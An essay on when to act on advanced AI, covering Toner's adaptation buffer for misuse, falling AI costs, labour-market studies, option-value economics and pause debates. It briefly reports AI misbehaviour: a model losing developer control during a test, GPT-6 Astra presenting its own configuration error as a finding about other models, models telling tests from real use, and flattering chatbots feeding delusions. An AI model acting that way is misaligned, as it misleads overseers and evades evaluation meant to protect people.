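Helen Toner's adaptation buffer is the time defenders have before criminals can freely use a new capability. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* starts from the fact that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching last year's best model gets cheaper. A government can keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but it can't keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of reach for long.

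She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin by watching a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner would use the time to train the people who run critical infrastructure, build new defences into widely used software, and plan for recovery after a major attack. She also suggests better disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment to guard against biological threats. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for such preparation to complement limits on what models can do.

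The buffer is short. It ends, at the latest, when anyone can download a model with the capability, because users can then remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it. In July 2026, AISI estimated that downloadable models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for October. On general benchmarks, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

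Suppose a health ministry needs two years to repair its hospitals' software, and the buffer lasts six months. If it starts when a leading model first becomes able to break in, it will finish 18 months after criminals can download a model that does the same. To finish in time, it has to start 18 months before the leading model can break in, which means relying on a forecast. Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to forecast specific capabilities better, and the other is to temporarily delay the spread of dangerous ones, for example by keeping the newest models private.

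### What happens when the price falls

An attacker must also be able to afford the AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of between five- and tenfold a year, of which about threefold comes from better algorithms. The table applies these rates to a task that costs $10,000 when AI can first do it.

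| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | $2,000 | $400 | $80 |
| 10-fold | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | $769 | $59 | $4.55 |

The real decline is probably steeper at the start. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by 66% a quarter just after that score was first reached, and by 32% a quarter two years later. If the rate slowed steadily from the first figure to the second, the $10,000 task would cost roughly $300 after one year and $30 to $40 after two. The cost would then fall fastest in the first months, when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

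As AI gets cheaper, more targets become worth attacking. Suppose an attack on a small clinic earns a criminal $1,000 on average but uses $10,000 worth of AI, so nobody bothers. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the attack becomes profitable after about 11 months. After two years, the original $10,000 would pay for 169 attacks. At that rate, a clinic that was safe because it was too small to be worth attacking loses that protection within a year, even if the best AI doesn't improve.

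The defenders' AI also gets 13 times cheaper every year, and a clinic could use it to search its own systems for flaws. But somebody still has to install and test each repair and keep patients safe while the computers are down, and the cost of that work doesn't fall as fast.

One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that the cost of a benchmark answer is only part of the cost of real work, which also includes retries, checks and a person to approve the result. This is a good objection for most businesses, but it probably applies less to criminals, who can run a hundred failed attempts for each success and don't need anyone to approve the results. Another reader suspected that investors were subsidising the prices. That would make the technology look more efficient than it is, but attackers would still pay the subsidised price.

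Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will work. Several threats could arrive together, or someone could find a way to make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Her argument also covers only misuse by people. A company that loses control of its newest model has no buffer either, because the danger comes from the most advanced system and can begin before its release, as in the July incident, which began in a test.

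### Mathematics and the sciences

Sixteen months after AI won its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that a draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. But Alpöge had also published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and other mathematicians confirmed within hours that it passed.

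OpenAI has also used AI to prove that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version in November, but that the company had not released the 1,147-page written proof. The result settles half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, which concerns the least energy a particle in the theory can have, is still open.

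These are large effects, and the AI that produced them still fails to meet many definitions of AGI. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the work immediately, whereas in biology somebody has to make the molecule and test it. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that GPT-6.2 helped design 322 proteins that a laboratory then made, and 35 of them (11%) attached to their targets. That is impressive for a general-purpose model, but a protein that attaches to its target still needs years of trials before it can become a medicine, and better AI can shorten only some of those steps.

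### Institutions that rely on spotting fakes

Many institutions rely on people being able to recognise a fake. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, US adults could identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, compared with about 50% for guessing. An insurer that pays claims based on customers' photographs has lost most of that safeguard, even though no AI had to do anyone's whole job.

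### Work

The effects on employment are harder to measure because other things were also changing when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Interest rates had risen sharply, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) is the best-known attempt to separate these causes. It uses monthly records for millions of American workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and sorts occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had no such fall. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to replace work rather than to assist with it.

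The study compared workers within the same firm to test rival explanations. If a company freezes all hiring because of interest rates, its jobs that are exposed to AI and those that aren't should suffer alike, so the freeze can't explain a gap between them. The pattern also held without technology companies. But the method can't rule out that a firm cut its exposed jobs in particular for some other reason, such as moving programming work abroad. Some of the decline also began very soon after ChatGPT came out, before most firms had made much use of AI.

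Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) found a similar pattern in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for staff to integrate generative AI into its work. Adopters began to employ fewer junior workers than comparable firms in early 2023, mostly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more. This evidence is also suggestive, because early adopters may differ from other firms in ways besides their use of AI.

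*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours. It found that chatbots had no significant effect on either, and it ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), written by two Anthropic employees, likewise found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed American workers. It did find that young people had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, though the result was barely statistically significant.

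All four findings could be true at once. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an exposed occupation. If their employment falls by 13% and nobody else's changes, total employment in the occupation falls by only about 1%, which would be hard to see in an average. A graduate who never got a first programming job also doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. Most likely, AI has reduced hiring for some entry-level jobs but has not yet caused widespread unemployment. Most of the data come from before the AI agents of 2026, so the studies can't show how those agents are affecting jobs now.

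### Where capable AI has changed little

AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis still can't do an ordinary research job reliably. Epoch AI, the research group behind the 13-fold cost estimate, tested this on its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. Each model got its own Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. The two best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI sets for its staff.

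In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. The models did well on clearly defined work such as coding, but badly on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

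In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's benchmark index. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do the job.

The result is strong evidence that AI can't yet replace researchers, but it understates how much of their work AI can do. If a test drops each task that AI masters, AI will always fail the tasks that remain. Hong and her colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task from the first round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that task.

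This also suggests that the change could be sudden. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time, with independent errors, completes the job correctly only 35% of the time, so a person has to check everything. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the job correctly 90% of the time. A firm might see little benefit for years, then a large one after what looks like a small improvement.

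For now, most firms report little financial benefit. Linford's *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (2026) reports that Apollo's chief economist found flat profit margins and flat inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at the 493 companies he examined outside the seven largest technology firms. Competition could explain the flat margins, since firms tend to pass savings on to customers when their competitors cut costs too. Flat revenue per worker is harder to explain if AI has made workers much more productive. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. So the delay is mainly in reorganising the work, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

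### Which effects come first

A new AI capability tends to have effects quickly when one person or a small team can use it without anyone else's cooperation, as a hacker can. Effects that depend on firms or hospitals changing how they work take longer, however good the model is.

| Effect | Who has to change what they do | When it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and convincing fakes | One person with access to a capable model | Almost at once |
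| Proofs that a computer can check | A small research team | Almost at once |
| Repairs to vulnerable software | Every organisation that runs it | Months to years |
| Fewer entry-level jobs | Employers | One to three years, if AI is the cause |
| Higher output across a whole firm | Managers and most of the staff | Years |
| New medicines | Laboratories, trial patients and regulators | Many years |

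The claim that large effects don't require AGI is therefore true of the top of the table and unproven for most of the rest. Even at the top, some effects depend on who has access. Criminals may be unable to use a model that only its developer can run, and they get the capability only when the buffer ends.

Attacks and the repairs that would stop them are in different parts of the table because attackers can switch to a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital has to find its old machines, agree on a time to take them out of service, and train staff on the replacements. Better AI helps both sides find flaws faster, but it speeds up this replacement work much less.

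## Whether waiting brings better information in time

A hospital that replaces its old machines this year may find out next year that it bought the wrong ones. If it waits, its managers will know more about what attackers can do, but attackers will have another year to exploit the old machines. Most measures on AI involve a similar choice. Waiting is worthwhile if, before people need the measure, they learn something that would change it.

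### The case for waiting

The European Union's AI Act shows the problem with starting early. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and organised it mainly around particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Negotiators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. Officials who started in 2023 would have known from the start that they needed them.

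Mistakes like this matter more when they are hard to undo. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered a wilderness that people could develop now or later, but could never restore. If people will learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone for now has an extra value, because it keeps both choices open. The OECD calls this "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in a 1994 book, arguing that a company should build a factory only if the expected profit is large enough to make up for losing the option to wait.

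Suppose a government can spend $100 million on a centre that defends against one kind of AI-assisted attack. There is a 50% chance that the attack becomes a serious threat, in which case the centre prevents $260 million of damage. Otherwise the centre is useless. Building it now has an expected net benefit of $30 million. If officials will know within a year whether the threat is real, they can wait and build only if it is. That gives them a 50% chance of gaining $160 million, for an expected net benefit of $80 million.

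This assumes that the attackers also wait. If $120 million of the damage would happen during that year, a centre built afterwards prevents only $140 million. Waiting is then worth $20 million, and the government should build now.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls the money spent on complying with a regulation a "sunk cost" and the permanent damage it prevents a "sunk benefit". Sunk costs are a reason to wait, while sunk benefits are a reason to act sooner. Sims writes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the sunk costs often have the larger effect in models of environmental policy, which favours waiting. But Sims re-examines that result for ecosystems with a tipping point, which are a closer match for AI if there is a point of no return.

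Both sides of the AI debate can appeal to option value. Opponents of a new law can say that legislators rarely repeal laws, and supporters of a pause can say that nobody could recall a superintelligence. A pause looks easier to reverse because companies could start training again, but a country that lost its lead to a rival during the pause might never regain it.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher also assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. For AI, that assumption is often doubtful.

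### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Economists have built models of AI adoption on different assumptions about learning, and have reached different conclusions.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society learns simply because time passes. In the model, every industry can switch to a new technology that raises economic growth but might cause a disaster, after which some industries could not switch back. The longer nothing goes wrong, the safer the technology looks. The best policy in the model is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later.

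In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster. If it does, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and each industry using the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to stop using it. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. A short delay also sacrifices relatively little when the long-run gains are so large.

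A planner can work out how much a quiet period teaches in this model. After *t* years without a disaster,

*odds of a disaster* = *starting odds* × e^(−*λt*)

where *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike if the technology is dangerous. With *λ* at 0.05, as in the example, two quiet years reduce the chance of a disaster from 20% to 18%, and ten reduce it to 13%. If a dangerous technology would usually cause its disaster within a couple of years (*λ* = 0.5), two quiet years reduce the chance to 8%. So waiting for reassurance works well for dangers that appear quickly, but a government that expects AGI within five years would learn little about slow ones.

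Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes nearly the opposite assumption. In his model, a harm comes to light only if people use AI, and wider use makes it more likely to appear. If the government can withdraw AI easily, it should sometimes allow full adoption even when it expects to lose by it at first, because the experience will tell it whether to continue. It should do so when

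*μ* ≤ (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*)

where *μ* is the probability that AI is harmful, *b* is its benefit in each of two periods, *d* is the damage if it is harmful, and *δ* is how much the second period counts relative to the first. Gans prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his own expression for the expected benefit gives a plus. With a benefit of 1, damage of 3 and *δ* at 0.9, the government should adopt AI if the probability of harm is below 49%. If it could learn nothing, the limit would be 33%.

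The table gives Gans's results on how the chance to learn should change the speed of adoption. An optimist is someone who would adopt AI without learning more, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

| How people learn about harms | If AI can be withdrawn | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, but pessimists may try a little |
| In a laboratory, as time passes | No change | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists should still wait |

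Some harms fit Gans's assumption well. The delusions that flattering chatbots encouraged, for example, would have been hard to discover in a laboratory, because they appeared only after many people had talked to the chatbots for a long time. But Gans is writing about harms such as misinformation and job losses, and notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern AGI. If using a superintelligence is the only way to find out whether it is safe, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards, people will discover any danger too late to act on it.

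*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning and recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and changes as evidence comes in. The company may know more than the regulator, but it also gains more from success or bears less of the harm, so it tends to go too fast. If it goes more slowly than the limit allows, it has probably learned something worrying, and society benefits from its caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee. Among policies with that guarantee, it is also the only one a regulator would always have good reason to stick to later.

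However, a government can't wait until it needs a speed limit to start creating one. The regulator in the model can already measure how far a company has scaled up and stop it from going further. A real government may need years to acquire those powers.

### Why there may be no clear signal

Officials who decide to wait usually expect to recognise the moment to act. In 2017, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no such moment would come for AGI. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three students with no actors, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

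According to Yudkowsky, nobody wants to panic over nothing, so everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others react. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, but once it sounds, everyone knows they can leave without embarrassment. He predicted that there would be many signs that AGI was near but none that worked like a fire alarm, because people would always be able to argue about what each sign meant.

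He added that even the inventors of a technology may not know how close it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. These famous examples were chosen in hindsight, so we can't infer from them how often inventors make this mistake, but they do show that waiting for the experts to agree is risky.

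People sometimes act on a danger before it is obvious. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that contained chlorofluorocarbons, seven years before scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. But manufacturers had cheap substitutes for those sprays, while a company asked to stop training better models has no substitute for them.

Even without social pressure, the evidence may come too slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed. Evidence is slow partly because companies keep important information to themselves. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous capability. The report dated quickly. It used evidence from before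 December 2025 and said that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, a small fraction of the task length METR measured in May 2026.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts risks by how soon they could arise. It accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. It postpones work on risks that would require capabilities nobody can yet foresee. Postponing that work is reasonable if AI improves without large jumps, as Google DeepMind expects. But the company also thinks progress may accelerate, which would leave less time to address those risks.

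The philosopher David Collingridge described a related problem in 1980, in *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from unpaved roads and couldn't have planned for suburbs that depended on cars.

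Collingridge's dilemma counts against acting early as well as waiting, since the commission would probably have written bad rules for traffic it couldn't imagine. Collingridge recommended choices that people can easily correct. Gans similarly suggests that governments fund several AI designs, including some that the market neglects, so that a safer one is available if the leading design proves harmful. He cites research on nuclear power, where military priorities led the industry to adopt reactors that weren't the best for safety or efficiency.

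Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, wants a pause now because he expects several basic disagreements about AI to remain unsettled until it is too late to change course. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50% and says that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. The estimate reflects those disagreements, and he doesn't claim that it is precise.

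One of those disagreements is about how soon superintelligence could arrive. Irving thinks it could take two to three years, or 10 to 20, according to Tom Reed's account of an interview with him. The largest uncertainty is whether AI will remain much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at those that need judgement. Waiting should help to settle this. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published the month after Irving's essay, is an example of useful evidence arriving within weeks.

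Irving's argument is stronger on alignment. AI companies have plausible plans for keeping a superintelligence under control, but all the evidence for them comes from models that are below human level in important ways. Waiting longer would allow more experiments on such models, but it wouldn't show whether the plans work on a superintelligence, because finding out would require building one. That justifies caution about building one, but it doesn't establish that the chance of disaster is as high as 50%.

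### Who heard an alarm in 2026

By late 2026 there were many warning signs. That summer, Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. In September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes joining its advisory panel. Gowers, also a mathematician, had until recently worried more about climate change. He joined because he didn't know how worried he should be about AI and wanted more people to think about it.

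That same month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone within a decade. His post received 156 million views, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, confirmed in a public reply that the worry was real. In October, *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* (Milmo, 2026) reported that the man who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports had resigned because he thought its "culture is broken".

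In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. Pinker (2026) separates AI safety from what he calls AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman complains that people on the left now deny what is happening with AI, much as people on the right denied climate change 20 years ago.

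This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted, because the same warnings convinced some people that the danger was real and others that the industry was exaggerating. But he may have been too pessimistic about the embarrassment of speaking up. After a Fields medallist had changed careers over AI and millions of people had read Coxon's post, it was much easier to say in public that AI might be dangerous, because people could see others taking the danger seriously.

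Those who responded fastest were mostly individuals who could change jobs or join a panel within weeks. Governments moved more slowly, and even California had only a recommendation for emergency powers, not a law. Another warning would help governments only if it left them enough time to act. In September, Miotti (2026) had already urged them in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* not to wait for "another warning shot".

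### How long measures take

California acted quickly, but it still took nearly two years to put rules for the largest AI developers into effect. Legislators spent most of 2024 on a stricter bill that the governor vetoed. SB 53, which requires these developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect a year later. The EU took much longer. According to a commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act began on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the Act was proposed.

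A new regulator takes time to start working after the law creating it passes. The United States created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by law in July 2010, and it opened a year later. Its main rule requiring lenders to check that borrowers could repay their mortgages took effect in January 2014.

How long it takes to secure model weights depends on the attacker. A 2024 RAND study estimated that companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they made this a priority, but that protection against the most capable states would take years of further investment.

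| Measure | Lead time | Ready if work starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| State law (SB 53) | 1 year | January 2028 |
| EU law with enforcement (AI Act) | 5 years and 3 months | Spring 2032 |
| New regulator opens (the US bureau) | 1 year | January 2028 |
| The regulator's main mortgage rule takes effect | 3.5 years | Mid-2030 |
| Specialist with an American doctorate | Usually 5 to 7 years | 2032–2034 |
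| Urgent data-centre security (RAND's estimate) | About 1 year | Early 2028 |

Governments can act faster in an emergency, and they can retrain people who already have most of the skills they need. But at the AI Act's pace, a government that waits until 2029 to begin a similar law could not enforce it until 2034.

### When to stop waiting

A simple model combines these considerations. Suppose a measure costs *C*, takes *L* years to work, and then prevents a share *e* of the loss *D* that AGI would otherwise cause when it arrives. The government can start now or wait *w* years. If it waits, there is a probability *q* that it will no longer have to pay for the measure, for example because companies have introduced the same protection themselves. Otherwise it pays *C* later. In either case, what people learn during the wait raises the share prevented from *e* to *e* + *g*.

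Acting now is better if

*e* × *D* × *P*(arrival between *L* and *L* + *w*) > *q* × *C* + *g* × *D* × *P*(arrival after *L* + *w*)

The left side is the protection lost by waiting, and the right side is the expected saving plus the value of having a better measure for every later arrival date.

Let the loss be 1,000, the cost 10 and the share prevented 10%. The measure takes three years, the wait would be two years, and there is a 50% chance of avoiding the cost. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year until it arrives, there is an 8.4% chance that it comes in the fourth or fifth year, so the left side is 8.4. The table compares this with the right side and repeats the calculation for other yearly chances of arrival.

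| Yearly chance of arrival | Protection lost by waiting | Gained by waiting if *g* = 0.002 | Gained by waiting if *g* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9 | 6.9 (wait) | 14.5 (wait) |
| 5% | 8.4 | 6.5 (act) | 12.7 (wait) |
| 20% | 18.4 | 5.7 (act) | 8.3 (act) |

At a 5% chance of arrival each year, waiting is better if *g* is above about 0.004, meaning that two years of learning would raise the share of the loss prevented from 10% to more than about 10.4%. Such a small improvement is enough because it would apply to every arrival after the fifth year, and there is a 77% chance that AGI comes that late.

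The harm from a two-year delay comes later than people might expect. If a measure takes three years to put in place, starting it at the end of 2028 instead of the end of 2026 means going without its protection in 2030 and 2031. The invented forecast in the opening section gives a 15% chance that AGI arrives in those two years and a 50% chance that it arrives afterwards. The left side is therefore 15 and the right side is 6 or 10, so the government should act now in either case.

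The government should also compare acting now with doing nothing. At a 60% yearly chance of arrival, acting now is slightly better than waiting, but AGI would probably arrive before the measure was ready. The measure's expected protection is 6.4, less than its cost of 10, so the government should look for a faster one.

The model's most important assumption is that a government has to choose between an early measure and a better one. Often it can act now and improve the measure later, as the EU did when it added general-purpose models to a bill it was already negotiating. At 5% a year, starting now and revising after two years beats waiting as long as the revision costs less than 3.4, about a third of the cost of the original measure. This is true however much people learn, because they can use what they learn in either case. Waiting is better only if revision costs more, perhaps because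 companies have already spent heavily on complying with the first version.

The likely value of *g* differs greatly between measures. A ministry writing rules for chatbots in schools could learn a lot from two years of watching how pupils use them. A company whose model weights are poorly protected already knows many of the steps it needs to take, so it has little to gain by waiting.

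## What acting too early costs, and which measures suit any date

A government that acts on AGI too early may waste money, delay medicines, lock in a bad rule, provoke a rival or exhaust the public's patience. These harms are small for some measures and enormous for others.

### Benefits that arrive late

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still calls for slower progress because he thinks work on safety is falling behind.

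Suppose, as a rough calculation, that advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the approximately 60 million deaths that occur each year. Delaying it by a year would then lead to 6 million deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance of extinction by 2100, so the delay would need to remove only a fortieth of the risk they estimated. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right, it would need to remove about a fifth.

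A pause might also last longer than intended. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that investment drives much of AI's progress and depends on momentum, so a pause would probably become an "AI winter", a long slump in funding. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of AI stopping for an extremely long time, and compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. People would remember that AI was valuable, as they did after the slump of the late 1980s, but that recovery took years. If a one-year pause turned into ten, it would have to remove ten times as much extinction risk to be worthwhile, or 0.75 percentage points. That is a quarter of the experts' estimate and twice the superforecasters'.

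Enforcing a pause has its own drawbacks. At a conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on training the most advanced models. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). This objection is stronger against a permanent ban than against a short pause, because inspectors would have few companies to watch at first and many more as training costs fell.

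### Rules tied to the wrong measure

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Legislators chose that measure because computing power was a reasonable guide to ability at the time. Developers then built reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from extra computation while they answer, and the threshold doesn't count that. Better algorithms also make the threshold less useful. If they cut the training computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, developers could match a model just over the threshold with a ninth of the computation two years later. The Act lets the European Commission change the threshold, which limits these problems.

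The legal website Lawfare similarly criticizes many American bills for treating AI as a static technology and defining it in ways that may not cover future models.

Even a company writing rules for itself can choose an unclear measure. An early-2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold at AI doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic later reworded it because this could mean doubling either the improvement in AI's abilities or the productivity of researchers. In Ajeya Cotra's simple model, described earlier, doubling research labour makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and doubling overall progress takes about nine times the labour. AI could therefore have reached the threshold years earlier if it was read as researcher productivity.

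### Rivals who speed up

In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. But the mistaken forecast had already helped push the United States to expand its own force, and in the arms race that followed, the Soviet Union spent much of the 1960s catching up.

A government that announces a race to AGI by 2027 could have the same effect on China, even if AGI is decades away. It can happen between companies too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic's strategy of leading the field so that competitors copy its safety practices, but concedes that leading also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that the strategy also leads competitors to copy the race to superintelligence,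 which is a bad trade if Anthropic's safety practices are inadequate.

The drawback of chip export controls grows with time because China can build up its own chip industry, as Toby Ord's example for Forethought showed. The United States introduced the main controls in October 2022, so China will have had only five years to do this if AGI arrives in late 2027, but 13 if it arrives in 2035. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety, which is sensible if AGI is close. A government unsure of the date could review the controls every two years against the progress of Chinese chipmakers.

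### Alarms that turn out to be false

In early 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain of swine flu. Fearing a pandemic, the US government set out to immunise the whole country, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December, after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare form of paralysis.

AI had a smaller false alarm in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, partly because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI released the model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but people still bring it up when a company calls a new model dangerous.

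Ord expects something similar in 2027, because many people heard of the *AI 2027* scenario and many journalists reported it as a firm prediction. This makes people less likely to believe later warnings, including correct ones. Forecasters can reduce the damage by stating in advance how likely they are to look wrong. Someone who gives even odds of superintelligence by a certain year has a 50% chance of seeing that year end without it.

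### Whether it is too early to pause

Ege Erdil told Patel in November 2026 that it was too early to pause. His main reason is that he puts the odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 10 to 20%, so a pause now would probably interrupt useful progress when there was no explosion to prevent. The episode's subtitle gives his second reason: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that starts before the public sees the need for it could collapse as soon as it begins to hurt the economy, and a second pause would be harder to get.

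Daniel Kokotajlo answered that unless somebody substantially slows the AI companies, people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years. If companies fully automate AI research in 2027, which he thinks is more likely than not, there may be no time for public understanding to catch up.

Under the plan Lifland sets out for his organisation, the United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race whatever terms it was offered, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks a domestic pause can't be enough, because making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

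Erdil's second reason is weaker than the first. If a leading company stopped training its best models, that might convince the public more than another year of warnings would. But if Erdil is right about the odds, a pause would very likely produce no visible benefit and become a false alarm like the one in 1976.

A limited pause would do less harm if it failed. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one leading company stop its capability research and invite others to join. The company would move its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if no others joined. It would lose some of its lead, but could limit the loss by deciding beforehand how long to wait.

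### Slowing down without stopping

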